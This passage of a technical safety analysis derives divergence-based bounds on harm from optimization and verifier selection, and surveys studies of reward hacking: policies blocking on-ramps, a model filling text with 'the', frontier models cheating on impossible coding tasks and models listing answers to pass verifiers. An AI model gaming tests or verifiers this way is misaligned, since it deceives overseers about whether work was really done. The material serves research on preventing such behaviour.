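With either figure, the adversarial sequence uses the KL budget very inefficiently. Keeping only the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's answers would also take 13.35 nats, and if rewards follow a bell curve, it would raise the average by about 4.9 standard deviations. The search therefore found no way to exploit Starling with little KL divergence. However, it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a stronger search might find one. Light-tailed rewards don't prove that optimization is safe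 either. Other researchers have seen true quality fall as they optimized a reward model harder, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the reward model's errors aren't independent of quality.

They ran two experiments with artificial errors to see the effect of a heavy tail directly. One simulated best-of-n for n from 1 to 65,536, adding a random error to each output's random true value. With a normally distributed error, the true value of the chosen output rose steadily with n. With most of the heavy-tailed error distributions, it rose at first, then began to fall somewhere between 100 and 1,000 draws. With the most extreme distribution they tried, it never rose noticeably above zero.

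In the other experiment, they trained a language model with about a billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The reward was the sum of a reward model's score, which stood for true quality, and a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later its text was mostly "the", and its reward passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues caution that the outcome depends on the training settings, and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

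## Why average and worst-case divergences give different guarantees

Against rare harms, a budget on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 gives a guarantee somewhere between the KL bound and the quantilizer's.

### The Rényi and chi-squared bounds

Write w(x) for the density ratio Q(x)/P(x), and let A be the set of harmful outputs, which has probability h under P. Let 1_A equal 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. The chance of harm under Q is then the average of w · 1_A under P. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives for any α above 1

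Q(A) = E_P[w · 1_A] ≤ (E_P[w^α])^(1/α) · h^((α−1)/α)

The average of w^α under P is the sum inside the definition of the Rényi divergence, so it equals e^((α−1)·D), where D is the divergence of order α in nats. Substituting this gives

Q(A) ≤ (h · e^D)^((α−1)/α)

As α grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the bound approaches h · e^D, the quantilizer's h/s. As α falls towards 1, the exponent approaches 0 and the bound approaches 1 for any budget, so the KL divergence needed its own proof. In the running example, h · e^D is 0.1024 for a 10-bit budget, which limits the chance of harm to 0.47 at order 1.5, 0.32 at order 2, 0.18 at order 4 and 0.13 at order 10.

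Order 2 has a sharper form. The average of w under P is 1 and the average of 1_A is h, so

Q(A) − h = E_P[(w − 1) · (1_A − h)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality at α = 2, the right side is at most the square root of the product of two variances. The variance of w is the chi-squared divergence, χ², and the variance of 1_A is h(1 − h). Therefore

Q(A) ≤ h + √(χ² · h · (1 − h))

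A process reaches this limit if it raises the probability of every harmful output by one factor and lowers that of every harmless output by another, so improving the bound requires knowing more about Q. The gain over the Hölder form is largest for small budgets. With no selection, the chi-squared bound is h, or 0.01% in the running example, while the Hölder form gives √h, or 1%.

The same steps work for harm that comes in degrees, and give E_Q[c] ≤ h + √(χ² · Var_P(c)), where h is now the average harm under P. This bound is finite whenever the harm has finite variance under P, even if its tail is heavy. Suppose harm under P exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, so its average is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. Any positive KL budget then allows infinite expected harm under Q, but a 10-bit limit on the order-2 Rényi divergence keeps expected harm to at most 1.5 + √(1,023 × 0.75),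 or about 29.

The heavier tail in the last section, where harm exceeds t with probability 1/t², has infinite variance, so an order-2 budget allows infinite expected harm. An order-3 budget still gives a finite limit. Hölder's inequality at that order uses the average of c^1.5, which is 4 for this tail, and a budget of 10 bits limits expected harm to 256.

### Three budgets compared

The table applies these bounds to the running example, using the exact limit in each case. It also gives the highest average score that each budget permits if the scores of accepted plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

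| Budget on | Harm allowed at 10 bits | Best average score at 10 bits | Budget that keeps harm to 1% | Best average score at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.81 | 3.72 | 0.05 bits | 0.27 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.32 | 3.45 | 0.99 bits | 0.93 |
| Max-divergence | 0.10 | 3.37 | 6.64 bits | 2.67 |

At 10 bits, switching from a KL budget to a max-divergence budget lowers the score by about a third of a standard deviation and cuts the worst-case chance of harm by a factor of eight. If the harm limit is fixed instead, the max-divergence budget gives the higher score. Guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of harm requires a KL budget so tight that almost no selection happens, while a max-divergence budget lets the user draw from the top 1% of plans and get ten times the improvement. So the stricter divergence lowers the score only if the number of bits stays the same,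 and there is no reason to keep it the same.

All three limits on the probability of a harmful plan reach 1 at 13.3 bits. A process that produces only harmful plans is P restricted to 1 plan in 10,000, and restricting P gives the same divergence at every order.

The guarantees differ because each divergence limits the ratio w in a different way. Here w is a plan's probability under the process divided by its probability under the base distribution. KL divergence is the average of log w over the process's plans, so a process with a 10-bit budget can give slightly over half its plans a ratio of 2²⁰. Order-2 divergence is the logarithm of the average of w, so a 10-bit budget keeps that average at or below 2¹⁰. A nonnegative quantity can exceed k times its average at most 1/k of the time, so at most 1 plan in 1,024 can have a ratio above 2²⁰. With a 10-bit budget for max-divergence, no plan can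 have a ratio above 2¹⁰.

### Ignoring a small probability

The higher orders are also so strict that they can be impractical, because one unlikely output can exceed any limit. Producing Kwa and colleagues' adversarial sequence 1% of the time gives a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but an order-2 divergence of about 1,330 nats and a max-divergence of about 1,335 nats. As with KL, a single output that P cannot produce makes both infinite.

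Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person, faces the same difficulty when it compares the results with and without that person's data. Its usual remedy is to ignore a small probability δ. Applied to selection, the condition is that for every set of outputs A,

Q(A) ≤ e^D · P(A) + δ

The chance of harm is then at most h · e^D + δ. The smallest δ that works for a given D is the sum of Q(x) − e^D · P(x) over all outputs x where Q(x) exceeds e^D · P(x).

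Exponential tilting with β = 2 on normally distributed scores has an infinite largest density ratio, so the max-divergence gives no bound. But if we cap the ratio at 230, the excess over the cap is only about 2% of Q's probability. In the running example, the chance of harm is therefore at most 0.023 + 0.020, or 4.3%. The KL divergence of 2 nats alone gives a bound of 28%, and the order-2 divergence of 4 nats gives 7.3%. The 4.3% is exact if the harmful plans are the highest-scoring ones.

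The guarantee does not cover the ignored part, which could consist entirely of harmful outputs, including some that P would never produce, so δ has to be small compared with the harm people are willing to accept. With a tolerance of 1% in the running example, setting δ to 0.1% only reduces the budget from 6.64 bits to 6.49. The same δ can do more harm if damage has no natural limit. If a plan could lose $1 billion, a δ of 0.1% adds up to $1 million to the expected loss, however safe P is.

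A process that really is best-of-n needs no δ. Mroueh's formulas give the best of 1,000 a chi-squared divergence of about 499, which bounds the chance of harm at 22% in the running example. The KL divergence gives a bound of 71%. The max-divergence gives a bound of 10%, very close to the 9.5% that occurs if every harmful plan outscores every harmless one. The higher orders are better suited to processes with a hard limit on w, and an intermediate order or a small δ suits processes like tilting.

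### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any set of outputs. The chance of harm under Q is at most h plus this distance. However, moving 1% of the probability to a plan gives a distance of 0.01 whether P produces that plan one time in ten or never, so the distance does not bound density ratios.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if a policy gets the highest expected reward it can within some total variation distance of a base policy, the only actions it makes more likely are those that are optimal for the reward. If it made any other action more likely, moving a little of that extra probability to an optimal action would raise the reward without increasing the distance, so the policy could not have been the best one within the limit.

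In the hospital example, maximizing savings under a total variation limit of 0.1 raises the probability of the plan that saves the most money from 0.001 to 0.101, and takes that 0.1 from the plans that save the least. Drawing from the top ten plans also gives the best plan a probability of 0.1, but it spreads the other 90% over plans that save nearly as much. Cohen and colleagues consider cases where the reward-optimal behaviour is itself the catastrophe. Under a total variation limit, the reward-maximizing policy then uses the whole budget to make the catastrophe more likely. This holds even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person, whereas their main theorem, on KL budgets, depends on flaws in a learned copy. A finite KL divergence from the base policy at least ensures that outcomes with zero probability under the base policy still have zero probability.

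Rare events show the difference in numbers. Set each budget so that a harm with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 can reach 1%, and then consider a much rarer harm that P produces one time in a trillion:

| Budget on | Limit on a one-in-a-trillion harm |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.99% |
| KL divergence | 0.18% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1 in a million |
| Max-divergence | 1 in 10 billion |

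The total variation limit takes no account of how rare the harm was.

Total variation also measures strong selection poorly because it cannot exceed 1. Mroueh's formula gives 0.70 for the best of 10, 0.945 for the best of 100 and 0.992 for the best of 1,000. From 100 draws to 1,000, total variation barely changes, while the possible harm in the running example rises nearly tenfold, from 1% to 9.5%.

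### When a proxy correlates with the true reward

All these bounds limit how much worse outcomes can get. With one more assumption, the chi-squared divergence can also show when selection improves them.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe how designers choose a proxy, the measurable reward that stands in for the true one. Designers imagine ordinary behaviour and pick a quantity that correlates with what they want. A traffic planner might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes, because the two go together when people drive normally. Formally, the proxy and the true reward must have a correlation r above 0 over the situations that a base policy produces. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

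Laidlaw and colleagues study policies that make a long series of choices, so their P and Q are occupancy measures, which are distributions over pairs of a state and an action. Each pair's probability is how often the policy is in that state and takes that action, with later steps counting for less.

Their bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Rescale the proxy S and the true reward T so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under P. With a correlation of r, we can write

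S = r · T + √(1 − r²) · N

where N is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with T. Under Q, the average of N can rise to at most √χ². Rearranging gives

E_Q[T] ≥ (1/r) · ( E_Q[S] − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

If the gain in the proxy exceeds the penalty, the true reward must have improved, even though nobody has measured it.

The guaranteed gain disappears quickly as selection gets stronger. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy follows a bell curve. Keeping the top half of outputs raises S by 0.80 with a chi-squared divergence of 1, so T rises by at least 0.25 standard deviations. Keeping the top tenth raises S by 1.75 with a divergence of 9, and the bound drops just below zero. With r = 0.99, keeping the top 1 in 100 guarantees a gain of 1.27, but keeping the top 1 in 1,024 guarantees none. A bound below zero doesn't mean the true reward falls. If both rewards were jointly normal,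 keeping the top tenth at r = 0.8 would raise T by 1.4.

A chooser that can reweight outputs freely is guaranteed some improvement if S has a lower bound. Setting w = 1 + εS for a small ε raises the average of S by ε, while √χ² is also ε and the penalty is only a fraction of ε. A policy acting in an environment may not be able to shift its behaviour this precisely, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that in general it is hard to guarantee that any improvement is available.

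They then trained policies with the square root of the chi-squared divergence as a penalty, and compared this with KL penalties in four realistic settings:

- **Traffic.** A few self-driving cars regulate the flow among human drivers. The proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps so that the highway ran freely, and the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.
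- **Pandemic.** The policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- **Glucose.** The policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy favours cheap treatment, and the true reward is the patient's health.
- **Language model.** A small reward model is the proxy, and a larger, more robust one plays the part of the true reward.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

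| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not trained |

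Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in every setting, and every kind of penalty prevented most of the damage. Whether the penalty compared actions or occupancy mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. The usual penalty compares action probabilities in each state. In the glucose setting, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty accounts for this because it compares the states the policies reach. For a language model that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are identical.

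Chi-squared did not always do better than KL. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalized divergence in states but not actions, the pandemic result was −10.24 with KL and −10.68 with chi-squared, and the KL result was the best in that setting. In traffic, however, the reward under the states-only KL penalty had a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand across runs, about ten times the size of the base policy's reward, which suggests that some runs went badly wrong. The comparison also overstates how well every method would do in practice, because it uses the penalty strength with the highest true reward, which a user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't identify. Chi-squared did well over a wider range of strengths, which is a point in its favour.

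### Planning for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the problem as a game in which an imaginary opponent responds to each policy with the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy under P. They then look for the policy that does best against this opponent. The opponent's best reply has a simple formula that, after allowing for the correlation, gives the lowest rewards to the states and actions whose density ratios the policy has raised the most.

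With the proxy and the true reward rescaled as before, the worst case is

E_Q[T] ≥ r · E_Q[S] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_Q[S]²)

This improves on the earlier bound by subtracting E_Q[S]² from the chi-squared divergence. That part of the divergence went into raising the proxy, and the opponent can't use it because the correlation fixes how the true reward responds. The new bound is never lower than the old one, and both become positive exactly when E_Q[S] exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²). The max-min version therefore gives a better estimate of the guaranteed gain, but it doesn't guarantee a gain for any additional policies. Optimizing it can still lead to a different policy, because it trades proxy reward against divergence at a different rate.

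Liu and colleagues compared it with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in the same four settings and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. They rescaled the rewards using the base policy's rewards, so a policy with a positive true reward improves on the base policy.

| Setting | True reward, earlier method | True reward, max-min | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
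| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policies have a better worst case in every row, as expected, since they were optimized for it. On the true reward, they did better in the pandemic and glucose settings and worse in the other three. The pandemic result matters most because the earlier method did worse than the base policy there, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. In the three settings where they did worse, the max-min policies gave up reward to protect against true rewards that were possible but didn't occur. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the designer trusts the proxy.

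Optimizing for the worst case gives up less true reward when the adversary has fewer reward functions to choose from. In another version of their method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This raised the true reward to 16.46 in traffic and 3.65 in the pandemic setting. The assumption helps less if the true reward depends on a feature that the designer left out. When they tested that case in traffic, the worst-case reward fell from 0.20 to −0.12.

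Both methods also need a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst case. Setting r too high did more harm than setting it too low. In the tomato world, a policy trained with r = 0.9 had a worst case of −8.92 when evaluated at r = 0.4, compared with −1.37 for a policy trained at 0.4. With no information about r, they suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4.

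Their experiments also showed that the implementation does not always match the bound. Nobody can calculate the density ratio exactly in these settings, so both methods estimate it with a neural network trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's. In the traffic environment, the earlier method's policy spent about 0.04% of its time in situations that the base policy never visited, which makes the chi-squared divergence infinite. A correct penalty would have ruled the policy out, but the network had received too little training to detect these situations. Training it longer halved that share but lowered the true reward from 16.91 to 10.26, below the max-min policy's reward.

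## Counting the verifier's own selection

The running example has so far counted only the choice among accepted plans, but a verifier that accepts 1 plan in 10 also selects. Let P₀ be the distribution of the generator's raw output and S the safe set. P is still the distribution of accepted plans. The verifier discards everything outside S, so each accepted plan becomes 1/P₀(S) times as likely as it was in the raw output. Because this factor is the same for every accepted plan, the Rényi divergence of P from P₀ is the same at every order, and the verifier contributes log₂(1/P₀(S)) bits of selection. For 1 plan in 10, that is 3.32 bits.

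### Adding the two counts

Suppose someone then chooses among the accepted plans, which produces Q. For every accepted plan,

Q(x)/P₀(x) = Q(x)/P(x) · 1/P₀(S)

The last factor is the same for every plan that Q can produce, so its logarithm simply adds to the divergence:

D_α(Q‖P₀) = D_α(Q‖P) + log(1/P₀(S))

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves the KL case for a language model whose outputs must satisfy a constraint. P is therefore the closest distribution to P₀ that always satisfies the constraint, because any further selection within the safe set adds to the total divergence.

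The bound on expected harm comes out the same from either starting point:

| Starting point | Harm rate | Bits | Bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted plans | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,024/10,000 = 0.1024 |
| Raw plans | 1 in 100,000 | 3.32 + 10 = 13.32 | 10,240/100,000 = 0.1024 |

The rate for raw plans counts only those that are both harmful and accepted, which is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Leaving out rejected plans is valid because Q never produces them and the bound holds for every harm function, including one that is 0 for every rejected plan. Using the full raw rate of 1 in 1,000 with 13.32 bits gives a bound of 10.24, which is true but vacuous. The dangerous mistake is to combine 1 in 100,000 with only the 10 bits of the final choice, which gives 0.01024, ten times too low.

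With a KL budget, the two starting points give slightly different limits. Ten bits from the accepted plans allow a 0.81 chance of harm, but 13.32 bits from the raw plans appear to allow 0.84. The second limit is higher because the yes-or-no comparison with P₀ groups rejected plans with harmless accepted ones, ignoring the fact that Q never produces rejected plans. It is therefore better to count a KL budget from the accepted plans.

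### When a verifier raises the rate of harm

The rate of harm among accepted plans is the raw rate multiplied by

(pass rate of harmful plans) / (pass rate of all plans)

In the running example this ratio is 1%/10%, so the verifier makes harm ten times rarer. It would make harm more common if harmful plans passed more often than harmless ones.

Suppose the hospital's specification caps the cost of a plan, and delaying urgent scans makes the cap easier to meet. As before, 1 raw plan in 1,000 is harmful and the verifier accepts 1 plan in 10, but now it accepts half of the harmful ones. Out of a million plans, it accepts 100,000, of which 500 are harmful, or 1 in 200. The verifier still applies 3.32 bits of selection, but the accepted plans are five times as likely to be harmful as the raw ones. Ten further bits of selection give a vacuous bound of 5.12, and keeping the bound at 0.1024 allows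 only 4.36 further bits.

A verifier that accepts 1 plan in 10 can't raise the rate of harm more than tenfold, since no density ratio exceeds 10. A stricter verifier can raise it further. If honest solutions are very hard to find, most of the plans that pass may exploit a gap in the verifier. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) studies the extreme case, using coding tasks that no honest program can complete, so every program that passes has cheated. Frontier models often cheated on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more.

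It is hard to know how often bad outputs pass on ordinary tasks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites Rajan's finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, accept an incorrect patch. The share of accepted patches that are wrong also depends on how often a model writes the kind of wrong patch that passes.

A statistical classifier is also limited in how well it can separate good items from bad. According to *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), the share of safe items a classifier passes is at most a constant times a power of the share of unsafe items it passes. Pushing the unsafe share towards zero therefore eventually blocks the safe items too. The bound has the same form as the Rényi bound on harm, with safe items in place of Q and unsafe items in place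 of P. The paper claims that formal verification escapes this limit, which is plausible for harms that the specification describes. For harms that the specification omits, a verdict is only statistical evidence, and the limit still applies.

### Submitting until something passes

A generator that draws independent plans from P₀ until one passes produces exactly the distribution P, as Kim and colleagues show. The retries add nothing to the verifier's 3.32 bits of selection, but they can hide those bits from someone who records only whether each job ended with an accepted plan. After 50 tries, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one plan has passed, so that person would calculate log₂(1/0.995) and attribute less than 0.01 bits to the verifier.

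If the generator may submit at most n plans, a simple way to count the verifier's selection is to add log₂ n bits, the limit for any choice among n draws. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a bound of this kind for a procedure that uses several models. The procedure draws a candidate from a randomly chosen model, tends to reject it if other models would rarely have produced it, and returns nothing after R rejections. The chance of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest models, whichever outputs count as unsafe. The key step is that the chance of at least one acceptance in R tries is at most R times the chance in one try.

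In the running example, the exact chance of returning a harmful plan levels off:

| Submissions allowed | Chance of returning a harmful plan | Bound, n × 1/100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.000065 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

These chances count returning nothing as safe. Among the plans that the procedure does return, 1 in 10,000 is harmful in every row.

Keeping the first acceptable plan therefore applies at most log₂ n or 3.32 bits of selection, whichever is smaller. Keeping the highest-scoring acceptable plan can apply the full log₂ n. With 10,240 submissions that is 13.32 bits, which matches the earlier total because about 1,024 of them pass. Tan mentions an even larger search by Goedel-Prover, a theorem-proving system that tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems and kept the first that worked. That is up to 14.6 bits.

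The verifier's selection counts for more bits if the generator learns from each verdict. Statisticians face the same problem when they test one hypothesis after another on the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that the information an analysis reveals about the data is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, plus a term for a small probability of failure. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) gives a similar limit without that term.

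The same counting works for verdicts. If the generator received made-up verdicts, with all T possible sequences equally likely, they would match the real ones with probability 1/T. Real verdicts can therefore make any output at most T times as likely as made-up ones do, so they add at most log₂ T bits of selection.

- If the generator submits up to ten plans and stops at the first pass, ten sequences can end in a returned plan, and the charge is 3.32 bits.
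- If it can continue after a pass and use all ten verdicts however it likes, there are 2¹⁰ sequences, and the charge is 10 bits.
- If it stops at the first pass but each rejection comes with one of 50 error messages, there are slightly more than 50⁹ sequences, and the charge is about 51 bits.

These bit counts are relative to the generator's behaviour under made-up verdicts, not to P₀. A generator that has received nine rejections may try something riskier than its first attempt, so the base rate of harm has to be estimated from plans written under those made-up verdicts.

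### Generators that have learned the verifier

Training a generator on a verifier's verdicts moves the verifier's selection into the generator, so the acceptance rate no longer measures it. In Tan's first run, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. If we treat that reward as an acceptance rate, the verifier's apparent selection fell from 5.5 bits to 0.8, even though the final programs had been through more selection than the early ones.

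The verdicts give only a lower limit on how far training moved the model from the original. By the data-processing inequality, the rise in pass rate in Tan's run requires a KL divergence of at least 2.2 bits and a max-divergence of at least 4.7 bits between the trained model and the original. The verdicts give no upper limit because they don't show whether the model spreads its probability over all the programs that pass or concentrates it on a few that exploit one gap in the verifier. Counting the possible sequences of verdicts doesn't help either, since 100,000 pass/fail verdicts allow up to 100,000 bits of selection.

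Some training methods aim at P itself instead of at acceptance. Kim and colleagues train a generator to imitate the accepted outputs of the original model, and then still reject whatever fails the constraint. Let T be the trained generator and T_S its accepted outputs. They prove that

KL(P‖T) = KL(P‖T_S) + log(1/T(S))

so a generator closer to P both wastes fewer attempts and has a guarantee of staying close to P after the filtering. This KL divergence runs from the base distribution to the selected one, however, which is the weak direction for rare harm. A gap of 0.1 nats in that direction still allows nearly 10% of outputs to be harmful when the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

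Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards all accepted responses equally, whether or not they are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this training under a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response. It tracks the acceptance rate, p, and the "hacked share", q, which is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Both can rise together. If p goes from 10% to 60% while q goes from almost nothing to 30%, the share of all responses that are correct rises from about 10% to 42%. If p then reaches 70% and q reaches 50%, that share falls to 35%, even though the reward has risen throughout.

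In this model, two effects drive q. First, wrong responses that pass contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so a larger share reinforces itself. Second, the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also favour or disfavour the wrong responses that pass. The second effect can outweigh the first, so q doesn't always grow.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the verifier gives the same verdicts whether the responses it accepts are right or wrong. For the same reason, no correction based only on that record, including regularization such as a penalty on divergence, can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses. That guarantee requires labels from someone who independently checks some of the accepted responses.

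Researchers disagree about how much damage a verifier's mistakes do in practice. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training is robust to wrongly accepted answers, and any exploitation comes from the original model. In the other, training amplifies it. Some of the disagreement may come from the kind of mistake. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with about 4 billion parameters to explain access-control decisions, in a setting where a program could calculate exactly which features mattered. They replaced this exact score with flawed versions:

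- One version gave full marks if the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing everything was a good strategy. Its score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when three decided the outcome.
- Versions with random errors weakened learning but did not lead the model to pad its explanations.
- A version that checked only the final decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps taught the model nothing.

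Training on the exact score raised it to 0.871 on average. The harm from the first flaw appeared in all ten replication runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven, but its size varied too much to predict. Random errors resemble a verifier that passes good and bad outputs at more similar rates, while the first flaw resembles the cost cap that favoured delayed scans.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in released models. They asked models to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains with red cars go east." Models trained on verifier rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the answer for each example instead, which passed the check. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models without such training did not. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the training caused the difference.

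*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that if nothing in the training objective favors dangerous models, training is unlikely to make them much more common than they are among untrained models with about the same loss. That condition fails when exploiting a gap earns more reward, as it did in Tan's run.

### What rests on the specification and what rests on the budget

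The proof and the budget support different conclusions about the plan that someone finally uses:

| Conclusion | Rests on | Effect of one more bit of selection |
|---|---|---|
| The plan breaks no rule in the specification | The proof and the world model | None |
| The chance of an unspecified harm is at most 0.1024 | The rate of 1 in 10,000 and the 10-bit limit | The bound doubles |

The first conclusion holds for every accepted plan, however hard the generator searched, though *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that current methods can't give strong assurances about frontier systems. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies the idea to an AI agent's actions instead of to the agent. Its proof doesn't depend on how the agent chose its actions, but it requires every action with outside effects to pass through the verified interface. *Beyond Red-Teaming*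 (2026) verifies classifiers that screen a language model's text, but it provides no certificate for categories of harm that the designers left out.

Errors in the world model belong with the unspecified harms. A search that favours high scores may find plans that look good only because the model is wrong, and the proof doesn't protect against them. The budget does, but only on average over what the process might choose, and only if the base-rate harm includes such cases.

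A good verifier also allows more selection under the same bound. With a raw rate of 1 in 1,000, keeping the bound at 0.1024 allows 6.68 bits of selection without the verifier and 10 bits with it. If scores follow the same bell curve before and after verification, the average score of the chosen plan rises from about 2.7 to 3.4 standard deviations. This partly answers the objection in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, that limiting optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The performance loss may still be too large where useful plans need far more than 10 bits.

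Recent proposals usually contain only part of this combination. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (2025) maximizes an objective subject to user-specified probabilistic constraints, so its guarantee covers only those constraints. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the density ratio between an optimized policy and a safe one, and sets the limit using labelled outcomes from the safe policy. Picking the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk is underestimated by chance, and the method corrects for this. It has no formal verifier and controls only harms recorded in the labels.

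Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, come closer. They select recordings of simulated robots for training another robot, and use 200 labelled recordings to certify that at most a fraction α of the selected ones are unsafe. The chance of wrongly issuing a certificate is at most δ. With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the method certified its selection on four of fifteen tasks and otherwise refused. Within a certified set, they can then favour recordings with high rewards, using weights between e^(−κ) and e^κ. Since no recording gains more than a factor of e^(2κ) relative to another, the unsafe fraction after weighting is at most

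e^(2κ)·α / (e^(2κ)·α + 1 − α)

With α = 0.25 and κ = 0.5, the limit rises from 25% to 48%. This is a max-divergence budget inside a certified set, but the certificate is statistical and covers the training data, not the behaviour of the robot trained on it.

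## When the base distribution is a learned imitation

The bounds so far start from the harm rate under P, which people usually believe is low because they trust someone, such as an experienced hospital planner, to write acceptable plans. An optimizer can't sample from a planner or calculate the probability of her next sentence, so in practice its base distribution is a model trained to imitate her past work. Let T be the trusted person's distribution and P the model's.

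In the running example, 1 in a million of the planner's plans is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the model's. With a max-divergence budget of 10 bits from the model, the chance of harm can reach 0.1024. Using the planner's rate by mistake would give 0.001, a hundred times too low.

Training would hardly reveal the difference. Imitation training raises the probability that the model assigns to the person's recorded outputs, which with plentiful data amounts to minimizing KL(T‖P). If T and P differ only in these two harm rates, KL(T‖P) is about 0.0001 nats, because KL divergence in this direction gives little weight to outputs that only the model produces.

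### The missing triangle inequality

Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can each be close to P and still be far from each other. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL(Q‖P) and KL(T‖P) can both be as small as we like while KL(Q‖T) is infinite.

The proof needs only two outcomes. The planner never delays an urgent scan. The model delays one with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1, and Q copies the model exactly. Then:

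- KL(Q‖P) is 0, because Q and P are the same.
- KL(T‖P) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε.
- KL(Q‖T) is infinite, because Q sometimes does what the planner never does.

In this example, the imitation's divergence from the person is infinite even before any optimization. Optimization makes the problem worse. If ε is 0.01, the model delays a scan 1 time in 200. A policy that always delays scans is then only ln 200 = 5.3 nats, or 7.6 bits, from the model, which is within a 10-bit budget.

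Changing "never" to "one time in a trillion" makes the last divergence finite but helps little, because the policy that always delays scans is then 27.6 nats from the planner and still 5.3 nats from the model.

With enough records, a model should learn that the planner doesn't delay scans in the situations the records cover, but it is harder to learn what the planner would do in other situations.

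### What a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out

A Bayesian imitator starts with many candidate models of the person, each with a prior weight. Each time the person acts, the imitator multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability the candidate assigned to that action. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

Cohen and colleagues study an idealized version called Solomonoff induction. Its candidates are all the distributions that a computer program could sample from. An n-bit program has a prior weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs start with more weight.

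Their main theorem is about an optimizer with an imperfect goal and a limit on its KL divergence from this imitator. It also involves a trigger, an event that has never happened before. One of their examples is a moment when the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

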